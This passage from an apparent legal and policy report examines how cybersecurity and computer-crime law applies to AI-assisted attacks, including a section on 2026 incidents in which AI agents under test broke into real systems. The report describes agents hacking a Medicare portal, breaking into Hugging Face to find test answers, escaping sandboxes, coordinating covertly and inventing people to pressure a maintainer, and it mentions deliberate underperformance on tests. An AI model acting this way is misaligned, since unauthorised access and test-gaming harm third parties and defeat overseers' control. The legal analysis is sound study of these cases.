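That responsibility falls on the operator. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues summarise the main duties in *What Next-Gen AI Tools Mean for European and US Cybersecurity*. Under NIS2, utilities and hospitals need policies for handling vulnerabilities, and must notify authorities within 24 hours of an incident with a "significant impact" on their services. Their boards must approve and oversee the security measures and can be liable for failures. Banks have similar duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which also requires them to have policies on installing fixes and to report any major computer incident within 24 hours.

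Unlike CISA's directive for American federal agencies, neither law sets a fixed deadline for installing a particular fix. Simon and colleagues expect regulators to ask whether companies have sped up their repairs in response to AI, and warn that patching within weeks may no longer be enough. For pump controllers, which engineers cannot restart at will, separating the networks may be more realistic than faster patching.

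| | AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | NIS2 and DORA, reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off? | Training above 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited a flaw | A significant or major incident |
| Who measures it? | The provider; the Commission can check | The manufacturer | The operator or bank |
| What follows? | Tests, safeguards and incident reports | A warning within 24 hours | A report within 24 hours |
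| Who is exempt? | Narrow models; research before release | Flaws that nobody has exploited | Most small operators under NIS2 |

Suppose attackers use an AI-written exploit to get through the waterworks' gateway and wreck the pumps. If NIS2 covers the waterworks, it must report the incident within 24 hours of noticing it. The gateway's manufacturer must report within 24 hours of learning that attackers used the flaw. The model's provider has two days under the Code, but only after it learns that its model was involved, which the waterworks' records may never show. The first two reports do not require proof that AI was involved, so in practice they are the ones authorities can expect to receive.

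## Break-ins by AI agents under test, and the law of computer crime

Computer-crime law punishes a break-in regardless of how capable the intruder's tools were, so it covers a criminal who uses an AI agent as well as one who types every command. But it requires a person with a guilty state of mind. In 2026, AI agents broke into real systems while the companies that made them were testing them, although nobody had told the agents to do so. The main US hacking statute probably does not cover those break-ins. Civil law is more promising, and California used it to sue OpenAI in November.

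### What the agents did

| Target | What the testers had asked for | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI agent) | Research on medical spending | 19 June | 24 September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI agents) | Solutions to ExploitGym tasks | 9–13 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Three organisations (Anthropic models) | A hidden text from a fictional company's network | April onwards | 30 July |
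| An open-source project and people connected with it (AISI's test agents) | A solution to a cyber range | 25–28 July | 4 August |

The Medicare agent was an internal OpenAI system without a public model's usual safeguards. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

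OpenAI and the Australian government were both slow to pass on news of the break-in. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, in an email to an address for tip-offs from the public. Officials noticed the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard of it after nine days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why government systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

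The agents that broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, were trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the agents stuck on these looked for answers elsewhere. They guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers and got in using exposed passwords and previously unknown flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the scoring would check how they had found it. About 700 agents took part, according to California's complaint as reported in An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026). Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets with apparent links to cyber tests.

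OpenAI had some warning in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent leave messages for other agents and noticed forbidden internet use. But the people who handled a related incident in July did not know how serious this behavior was. OpenAI commissioned two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze what happened. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7–13 July. Their analysis therefore cannot establish what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June, which matters a great deal for liability.

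After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs for similar cases and found six in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. The prompts had told the models that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access. Both statements were false because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the three models did. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, took passwords, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped once it concluded that the system was real. Anthropic told the organisations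 on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

AISI had deliberately given its test agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm (*Incident Report*, 2026). A faulty prompt had led agents in some runs to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that AISI also had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

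Other cases came to light later. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that in May OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems to share test answers. OpenAI disclosed these cases only after outside researchers found them. Meta and Google have also reported break-ins by their models.

### Access and authorisation

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main US law against hacking. Its broadest offence, in 18 U.S.C. 1030(a)(2), applies to anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by intentionally exceeding the access they have. It covers almost any computer connected to the internet, including foreign ones whose use affects US commerce or communication.

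Access is the easiest element to prove. The agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and copied data from them, and a court would hardly care that software had chosen the commands.

Authorisation has to come from the owner of the computer. Anthropic could permit an attack on an invented company, but not on a real company with the same name. The Medicare portal is a slightly harder case because anyone may use it to look up statistics. However, the agent made the server carry out instructions and read internal files after the portal had refused it. That conduct fits the Supreme Court's holding in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them.

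AISI's case is weaker on this element. GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, lets anyone open an account and propose code. The agent broke GitHub's terms of service, but that does not by itself amount to entering a closed part of a computer. A prosecutor would do better to allege an attempt to plant harmful code, which is a separate offence. British law would also be more relevant, since AISI is a British government body.

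### Who intended the break-in?

The word "intentionally" in the statute causes most of the difficulty. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must show that defendants knew, at the time of access, the facts that made it unauthorised. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not pursue a CFAA charge over these break-ins under the present statute.

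Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, illustrated the importance of this element to senators. He said that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on Hugging Face, they would read like an indictment that contained the defendant's confession. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". A similar message from an employee would be excellent evidence for a prosecutor.

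If the law treated models as people, Anthropic's three cases would probably have different outcomes. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real but carried on. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A human who honestly made that mistake might lack the knowledge that the offence requires. The research model stopped, but only after it had broken in. However, courts do not attribute criminal intent to software. Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah doubts they are ready to, The Straits Times reports in *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*.

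A US company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job and for its benefit, but normally someone at the company must have had the guilty state of mind. OpenAI's staff chose to run the tests with reduced safeguards, but no public evidence suggests that any of them wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems or knew that the agents were doing so.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, thinks this defence gets weaker with each incident, because the first company could say it did not know its agents might do such a thing, but nobody can say that after the second, third or fourth case. Anthropic's figures could support this argument. It found three separate incidents in about 141,000 runs. If a company repeated that many runs without fixing anything, and incidents occurred independently at the same rate, the chance of at least one more would be 1 − e⁻³, or about 95%.

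Such a company would almost certainly break into somebody's computer, but it would not know in advance whose or when. Courts seldom treat this kind of statistical certainty as intent. A large construction firm knows that some of its workers will be hurt over the years, but it does not intend their injuries. Kajunju's argument therefore supports a finding of carelessness better than one of intentional access. The case for intent would be much stronger if staff watched an agent enter a particular company's system and let it continue.

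Section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the CFAA also makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and then recklessly cause damage. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), an article by lawyers at Ballard Spahr, suggests that this could apply to a company that deliberately disables safeguards while leaving a network connection open. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* reads the text more naturally. It objects that recklessness relates only to the damage, so a prosecutor still has to prove intentional access.

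No court has decided how to determine intent when a program causes an intrusion that no human wanted. In the closest recent ruling, on 5 August, a US appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win a CFAA claim against Perplexity, whose agents had entered Amazon customers' accounts. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* notes that those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling gives little guidance on an agent that acts for nobody.

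None of these problems arises when a criminal gives the order. The hacker who sent agents against more than 1,200 sites wanted them to break in, and it does not matter that he let them choose the method. Executive Order 14409 calls for priority enforcement in such cases, where the obstacle is finding and arresting the hacker.

### Negligence and consumer protection

In a negligence case, the victim can win by proving that the company failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm and that this caused a loss, without proving that anyone intended the break-in. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told AFP that OpenAI, if sued, could point to the lack of precedent, but that later defendants could not. He said that proving such an incident was foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

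The evidence on foreseeability is already fairly strong in OpenAI's case. Its own technical report showed that it had missed several warning signs before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A court would still have to look at each incident separately. OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolation, Anthropic's models had a connection that the company did not know about, and AISI had opened the connection on purpose. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that treating these failures as the same would lead to the wrong remedies.

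Some experts would go further and make even careful companies pay. Jack Nelson, deputy general counsel at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked (Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026)). The comparison supports a stricter rule than the one he described, because in American law a tiger's keeper is usually liable even if the cage was locked. Under strict liability, victims would not have to reconstruct a laboratory's security decisions, but careful testers would have to pay for accidents they could not have prevented.

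The CFAA lets some victims sue for damages, generally if they have lost at least $5,000. But it expressly rules out claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software, and a developer would certainly cite that exclusion. The exclusion does not apply to an ordinary negligence claim, but such a claim still requires a willing plaintiff, and Hugging Face, the most obvious one, has decided not to sue.

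Public authorities have therefore turned to consumer protection law. *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in July to find out whether its safety controls had broken state law. Some of Johnson's interviewees thought the Federal Trade Commission could treat these hacks as an unfair or deceptive practice. The state AI laws are of little use here because their reporting duties mostly apply only when harm is catastrophic. MIT Technology Review concluded that OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the incidents.

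On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 cases. The figure of 80 counts losses of control, which were not necessarily successful attacks. The complaint also describes an agent that escaped during a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours.

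California is seeking penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe at most $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The requested injunction matters more, since a judge could order specific safeguards and penalize the company for ignoring them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

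### Should Congress create a new offence?

In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (2026), Bahrad Sokhansanj argues that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in and that Congress may need to act. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators", according to Mills's *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (2026). Bailey is unsure this would help, because laws like the CFAA are supposed to be neutral about technology.

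Congress could create an offence that covers people's decision to start an agent. It would punish anyone who runs an agent while consciously ignoring a substantial risk that it will enter other people's computers. Prosecutors would then need evidence of what staff knew at launch, such as earlier incidents and ignored alarms, and would not have to decide what the agent intended.

A company that expected prosecution might delete its records or never search them for break-ins. Anthropic found its cases by searching its own records, and without that search the affected organisations might never have known about the break-ins. Congress could reduce this risk by treating companies more leniently if they promptly notify their victims, and by making concealment a separate offence.

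### Laws against attack tools

Some countries also punish people who make or supply the tools for a break-in. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to do so. It applies to anyone who produces or supplies a program "designed or adapted primarily" to commit offences such as illegal access or interference with data, intending that others use it for such an offence. It excludes tools for authorised testing or for protecting a computer system. Countries can opt out of much of the article, and the United States has done so for tools that damage data or disrupt systems.

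A general-purpose model almost certainly fails the "primarily" test, for much the same reasons that it probably isn't "specially designed" under the export rules. The word "primarily" concerns purpose, so a model could be capable enough to meet OpenAI's definition of Critical and still fall outside Article 6. The treaty's drafters considered covering every program that could be used to commit a crime but rejected the idea. Their explanatory report says the wording will usually exclude dual-use devices.

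The word "adapted" covers more cases. A criminal who strips the refusals from an open-weight model, trains it further on exploits and sells it as a hacking service has probably adapted it primarily for crime. The attack system that CyberCartel built around several models could qualify too. OpenAI also reduces its models' refusals, but for authorised tests, which the treaty protects. ARTEX falls between these cases because it also has lawful uses.

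Britain implements the article through section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which has no "primarily" test. It applies to anyone who makes, adapts or supplies an "article" (which includes any program or data) intending it to be used for a computer offence, or who supplies one "believing that it is likely to be used" in that way. Under official guidance, prosecutors consider, among other things, whether the article has widespread legitimate uses, which restores much of the "primarily" test.

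The belief test could still trouble a developer that publishes model weights. Suppose people download a model a million times and one download in 10,000 goes to a criminal. The developer can be sure that about 100 criminals will get the model, but any particular copy is very unlikely to be used in a crime. A developer that knows these figures might be guilty if "article" means the model, but is safe if it means the individual copy. Courts would probably read it as the copy, since the other reading would also cover makers of ordinary scanning tools. Just Security explains that the many lawful uses of generative AI make it hard to show that its developers intended the unlawful ones.

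Section 3A is more useful against the customer. Someone who gets a model to write an exploit for the waterworks' gateway, intending to use it, has committed the offence before sending any command to the gateway, and nobody has to test the model or measure any damage.

Section 3ZA of the same Act punishes the most serious attacks, which are unauthorised acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption to health services and to supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel. Stopping the town's pumps for days would very likely qualify, and the section sets no minimum number of victims or financial loss. Government networks are not on the list, so an attack on a tax office would have to damage the economy or national security to qualify.

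| | CFAA, section 1030(a)(2) | UK Act, section 3A | UK Act, section 3ZA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off? | Intentional unauthorised access that obtains information | Making, supplying or obtaining a tool for computer crime | An unauthorised act that risks serious damage |
| Who measures it? | Prosecutors and a court | Prosecutors and a court | Prosecutors and a court |
| What follows? | Up to one year in prison, or five in more serious cases | Up to two years | Up to 14 years, or life if it endangers lives or national security |
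| Who is exempt? | Anyone with the owner's permission | Suppliers who neither intend nor expect criminal use | Anyone who does not know that the act is unauthorised |

Under section 3ZA, recklessness about the damage is enough, but the defendant must know that the act is unauthorised. If a laboratory's agent strayed into a British waterworks' network and stopped the pumps, prosecutors would face the same gap as in the United States, even if people died.

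### Investigations up to December 2026

The FBI had not announced any investigation by late September. Its director, Kash Patel, told Hawley at a hearing that the bureau should pursue people who create models intending to commit a crime. That standard would exclude every laboratory in these cases. Hawley has opened his own congressional inquiry. Mills reported on 13 October that prosecutors had filed no criminal charges. California's suit is civil and has not yet gone to trial.

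A separate lawsuit seeks a court order against further break-ins, as Constantin (2026) reported on 30 September in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. OpenAI says the suit is without merit.

Australia has gone furthest in examining a break-in at a public service. After the Medicare breach, it set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation with help from its signals intelligence agency. On 23 November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. It plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

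## The triggers compared on the same four systems

None of the laws, orders and company rules described so far covers both a frontier model that could attack infrastructure and a less capable model that someone is using to attack it. Four hypothetical systems illustrate why.

- *The closed model.* A large company trained it with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It writes zero-day exploits in tests, but the version on public sale refuses to.
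- *The water attackers' system.* Criminals built a harness around an open-weight model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the general compute thresholds in both American and European law. They used an exploit for a published flaw to get through the waterworks' gateway, and stopped the pumps for three days. The damage came to $20 million, and nobody was hurt.
- *The bank's scanner.* A bank connected the same open-weight model to a harness of its own. The scanner finds flaws in the bank's software and writes an exploit to prove each one. The bank also runs it at its Singapore branch.
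- *The panel finder.* A weak model reads the results of an internet scanning service, picks out control panels, and looks up the manufacturers' factory-set passwords. Its user tries one of them and gets into a pumping station.

The table applies Biden's revoked order and the FRONTIER Act as if they were in force, and OpenAI's "Critical" level as if every developer used it.

| Rule | Closed model | Water attackers' system | Bank's scanner | Panel finder |
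|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical level | Probably | No | No | No |
| Executive Order 14110, compute figure | Yes | No | No | No |
| Executive Order 14409, classified test | If the developer takes part | No | No | No |
| US export rule on intrusion software | Probably not | Only the harness, if someone exports it | Probably, but an exception removes the licence | No |
| Order like the letter of June 2026 | If officials name the model | No, the weights are public | No | No |
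| SB 53 | Yes | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | No | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| NIS2, incident reporting | No | Yes, if it covers the utility | No | Only if the service suffers |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | No | Yes | No | Yes, after the login |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | No | Yes | No | Yes |

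### Misses and false alarms

The rules based on training compute or test results don't cover the system that stopped the pumps. Its model is too small for the compute thresholds, and its developer never asked the NSA to test it. Even if SB 53 had no compute threshold, the $20 million in damage is only 2% of the $1 billion in the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

Legislators could lower the compute threshold to 10²⁴ operations, but any rule based only on the model would treat the bank and the criminals alike, because the bank's scanner and the criminals' system run on the same model. The two differ in whether the computer's owner has given permission, and of the rules in the table, the computer-crime laws address that most directly.

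The panel finder has almost no hacking ability, and a capability threshold low enough to include it would probably also include an ordinary search engine. Like most of these rules, computer-crime law applies only once the user has logged in, although section 3A may apply earlier, when he obtains the list of passwords intending to use it. How the Cyber Resilience Act applies depends on whether a factory-set password counts as a flaw in the product.

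The bank is the clearest false alarm in the table. It sends an exploit-writing tool to Singapore, so it has to work out whether the export rule applies and whether it qualifies for the exception. This is only a minor burden for a large bank. A statute covering every system capable of "automated vulnerability discovery and exploit generation" would do far more harm, because it would also restrict the bank's scanner at home.

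A trigger is right to catch the closed model, because a thief who stole its weights could remove the refusals, so it makes sense to require the developer to test the model and guard its weights. But ordinary customers get little from it. In an OpenAI test of advanced hacking requests, the public GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 1.5% and GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for vetted defenders, at 95%, CyberScoop reported. The gap between the two versions is a reason not to ban the restricted product.

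State laws differ in how well they would protect an authorised test. The disclose.io project, which promotes legal protection for security researchers, compares their wording in its August 2026 post *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. Michigan's bill, HB 4668, refers to a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", regardless of who authorised it. California's wording excludes work that a person directs, but an automated scanner may run for hours without meaningful oversight, in which case only the damage threshold clearly keeps it out of the definition.

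Connecticut's law solves this by defining a cyberattack as access without authorisation, or beyond it, that impairs the integrity or availability of data or a system. The bank's scanner is outside this definition however autonomous it is. But because the definition requires impairment, it may not cover an intruder who only copies taxpayer records.

### Why a capability test can't stop at critical infrastructure

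The waterworks' gateway is an ordinary office product that a hospital or a shoe shop may also use. Similarly, a model that can exploit a flaw in PHP can attack a tax office's website or a florist's. A test of exploit generation on such software measures the ability to attack any organization that uses it, so a law can't use the test to single out models that are dangerous only to critical infrastructure.

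Legislators could restrict the test to industrial controllers, but this would miss most of the route to the pumps, which runs through office computers. Mythos Preview got stuck on the office computers in AISI's industrial range in April. Similar controllers also run bottling lines and supermarket refrigerators, which aren't critical infrastructure.

Harm and conduct triggers avoid this problem because they start from a victim or a target. Authorities know that the flooded control room belongs to a water utility rather than a brewery. NIS2 lists the kinds of organisation it covers, and section 3ZA of the British act lists the services whose disruption makes an attack more serious. But these rules usually apply only after somebody has attacked, or at least created a serious risk.

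A legislature can require capability tests for powerful models in general, and tie infrastructure-specific duties to operators and to attacks on them. A capability law meant to cover only threats to power and water will either cover much more than those threats or miss the ordinary software through which attackers get in.

### Should the law regulate the model or the whole system?

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that hacking ability is a property of the model and its harness together. They planted nine vulnerabilities in a program of about 550 lines and searched for them with a very small model of 1.2 billion parameters. With a full harness, which included pattern-matching rules, hand-written test inputs and a tool that detects memory errors, the system found all nine in about four minutes on a laptop.

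When the researchers then removed the hand-written parts, the model identified two of the nine flawed lines but couldn't produce an input that triggered any of the flaws. In the full system, another component had already made the one finding credited to the model, so the results came almost entirely from conventional software.

This striking result comes from one artificial program, and the researchers had adjusted the harness to it over five versions. They didn't test a larger model, so the experiment can't show how much a better model would have managed alone. An early version reported a perfect score because the scoring code had read the answers from comments in the program. A regulator who relied on one combined number could easily have missed this error.

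Riegler and colleagues also cite AgentFlow, a much larger study. With the same model, success rates on 89 tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the harness. A separate AgentFlow search with an open-weight model used 192 graphics processors for a week and found ten zero-days in a production web browser. Together with the small experiment, these results make it hard to defend a legal threshold that specifies a score but not a harness.

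Measures of safeguard failure can also mislead. In another of their experiments, an automated judge rated 40% of attempts to bypass Claude Sonnet 4's safeguards as successful, but a human reader found no usable harmful content in any of the answers. For GPT-4o, the judge's figure was 60.9% and the reader's was 45.8%. A rule that rejected every model above 30% on the automated measure would have rejected both. The reader worked alone and kept no record of individual decisions, but three automated graders using a stricter scale also found GPT-4o's answers more harmful. An export order triggered by a reported bypass, like the one in June, needs this kind of check on what the bypass produced.

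If the harness supplies much of the ability, somebody has to be responsible for testing the model and harness together, and the model's developer may never see that combination. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already has a comparable rule for products, which makes manufacturers responsible for the security of the components they build in. But the AI Act has no clear category for harness builders. Under the Commission's guidance, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute, and building a harness uses no training compute.

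One objection is that the builder of a harness "puts into service" an AI system and so already counts as a provider. Riegler and colleagues reply that many harnesses are used only within the organisation that built them, and that the duties on companies further down the chain do not include testing for offensive ability. Their proposal would bind those who publish or rely on capability figures, such as evaluators and buyers, and they accept that criminals would ignore it.

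The better objection is that a good harness takes expertise. The harness here took months of work, and the small model was useless without it, which suggests that restricting frontier models still stops the typical attacker. Riegler and colleagues answer that organised criminals and state groups have the expertise, and that anyone can use a harness once somebody publishes it. ARTEX supports the second point. But Mythos Preview needed only a simple harness and a paragraph of instructions, so the model still matters a great deal. The law therefore has to cover the model as well as the harness, which can make a weak model dangerous.

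### Can a shared minimum test work?

Each developer now chooses its own cyber threshold, if it has one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a minimum threshold for all developers, which any company could make stricter. The proposal starts from expected harm, which is the number of attacks attempted in a year multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage per success.

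Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, each success causes $2 million in damage, and a publicly available model raises their success rate from 1% to 3%. Expected annual damage then rises by $40 million, from $20 million to $60 million. If selling the model only to vetted customers reduces that increase to a tenth, the model adds $4 million in expected damage. Whether a model is acceptable can therefore depend on how it is released.

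Anterola and colleagues calculate from their own rough estimates that keeping the harm from a model able to take over a company network below $1 billion a year would mean limiting it to about 1.5% of the harm expected with public access. That implies about $67 billion a year with public access. The figure assumes that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, but the actual cost could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It also adds up a year's attacks, whereas SB 53 counts a single incident.

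Their 1.5% is only coincidentally the same as the share of hacking requests that the public GPT-5.6 Sol completed. How much harm restricted access prevents also depends on stolen accounts, false identities, bypasses and theft of the weights. Anterola and colleagues say auditors would have to measure these before anyone could claim that a particular scheme was safe enough.

Their proposed trigger would require stronger safeguards from a developer if its model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, at a rate "distinguishable from zero". The trigger doesn't depend on the dollar estimates. Testers would set the harness, the 100-million-token limit and the number of attempts in advance. Higher levels would cover autonomous vulnerability discovery and complete attacks on hardened targets.

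The statistical rule needs to be fixed because one lucky run can still trigger it. Anterola and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed zero, but with the method they chose, a single success is enough to meet that requirement. More attempts also make the rule more likely to be triggered. A model with a true success rate of 1% would trigger it about 10% of the time in ten attempts and 63% of the time in a hundred.

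A better rule would require the lower end of the 95% interval to exceed, say, 5%. A system would need at least three successes in ten attempts, or eleven in a hundred, to meet it. Anterola and colleagues avoided such a figure because somebody would have to defend it, but legislators already have to defend numbers they choose, such as speed limits.

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Anterola and colleagues excluded one test because models already scored about 93% on it. For the discovery level they chose the full CyberGym set, citing a best result of about 20%. But the best models had nearly saturated CyberGym by June, a month before the paper appeared. An old test can still serve as a minimum, but it can't distinguish the higher levels, so a public body would have to keep replacing the tests for those levels.

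A bigger problem is that a model can fail the test and still be dangerous. Riegler and colleagues call a developer's result a lower bound, because someone with a better harness or more computation may get more out of the model. Some models can also deliberately underperform. Testing every model with the same harness makes companies' results comparable but doesn't solve this problem. On The Last Ones, results improved by up to 59% when testers raised the token limit from 10 million to 100 million, with no sign of levelling off.

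Regulators could ask for two results, one obtained under fixed conditions for comparing companies and another showing the most that skilled testers can get from the model. The second would be the safer basis for deciding on safeguards. Outside testers could apply the shared minimum today, but Anterola and colleagues note that no authority can enforce it. They see the EU's code of practice, or a successor to SB 53, as the most likely route to enforcement.

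### When open-weight models catch up

Even a perfect test of closed models is much less useful if attackers can soon download a comparable model. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, February 2026) argues that filtered training data, refusals and access limits all fail against someone who controls the weights. It also argues that attackers don't need excellent models, because cheap attempts on thousands of targets can be profitable even if most fail. The hacker who later broke into more than 100 companies fits this description well.

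They propose that defenders should build attacking agents themselves, confine them to audited cyber ranges, and use the findings to build agents that can only defend. The audited ranges are a sensible precaution after the break-ins of 2026. It is more doubtful that an agent can be "defensive-only", since anyone who steals its report on a flaw it found to repair would learn about the flaw too.

Controls on access to closed models also have gaps. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Export law didn't forbid this, although the Pentagon lists all three parent companies as linked to China's military. Companies can also train a rival model on a closed model's answers, which is called distillation.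 OpenAI suspended users connected to Alibaba because it suspected distillation.

The usual reply is that limits gain time. Riegler and colleagues accept that restrictions delay particular exploits against particular products, but think they do less to delay the general ability, which several developers reached at about the same time. The security expert Alex Stamos argued similarly against the June export order. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, he told Hendrix (2026) that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs but could be beaten, though he rated its exploit writing highly.

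How useful a delay is depends on how fast defenders can act. AISI put the lag at four to seven months, and the PHP maintainers needed about ten weeks for a difficult repair, so a software maker could fix a good deal in that time. Operators benefit less, because a pump controller that no longer gets fixes will be just as vulnerable after seven months. The delay helps the waterworks only if its staff use it to take equipment off the internet and separate the networks.

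### Security researchers and verified access

Filters meant to stop attackers can also stop security researchers. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, commercial models blocked its first attempts at analysis, so its staff used an open-weight model on their own machines, according to the disclose.io post. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates.

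AI laws could make this worse even if they don't mention researchers. Several state laws require large developers to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks. Developers have to show that they have reduced the risk, and the easiest way is to refuse doubtful requests. NIST acknowledges in draft guidance that security research and misuse may look alike without more context. But disclose.io calls this effect an inference, since no statute requires the filters and companies used them before the laws existed.

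Refusals can hurt honest users more than criminals. CyberCartel sent any request that Claude refused to another model, but a bank's lawyers may forbid its testers to do the same. Researchers still have options, as Hugging Face showed, but they mostly lose access to the best model. That loss matters most when they're trying to find a difficult flaw before an attacker does.

Developers have offered verified access as the remedy. OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and announced in April that it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) describes the procedure. Individuals prove their identity online, and companies apply through an OpenAI representative.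 People who also show that they work in cyber defence can apply for higher levels of access, the highest of which includes a model that analyses compiled programs for flaws without the source code. OpenAI may limit access for customers who don't want it to keep a record of their requests.

This is a much broader group than Anthropic's Project Glasswing admits. Gold (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* that Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said the company should not be alone in deciding who gets its tools. Broader access helps small defenders but also gives criminals more accounts to steal. A tester with a verified identity could still attack a company that hasn't given her permission, although investigators would then know whom to look for.

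Independent researchers may find it hardest to qualify. New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited universities doing academic research but not people working alone. Disclose.io therefore wants developers to publish what "vetted" means, so that people without an employer can meet the standard. It also wants each bill to state that developers need not restrict good-faith research on systems the user is allowed to test. A developer's lawyers could cite that provision if an auditor asked why the model answers such requests, though it wouldn't force the developer to help anyone.

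Federal policy gives weaker protection. The Justice Department tells prosecutors to decline hacking cases against good-faith researchers, but researchers can't enforce that policy in court.

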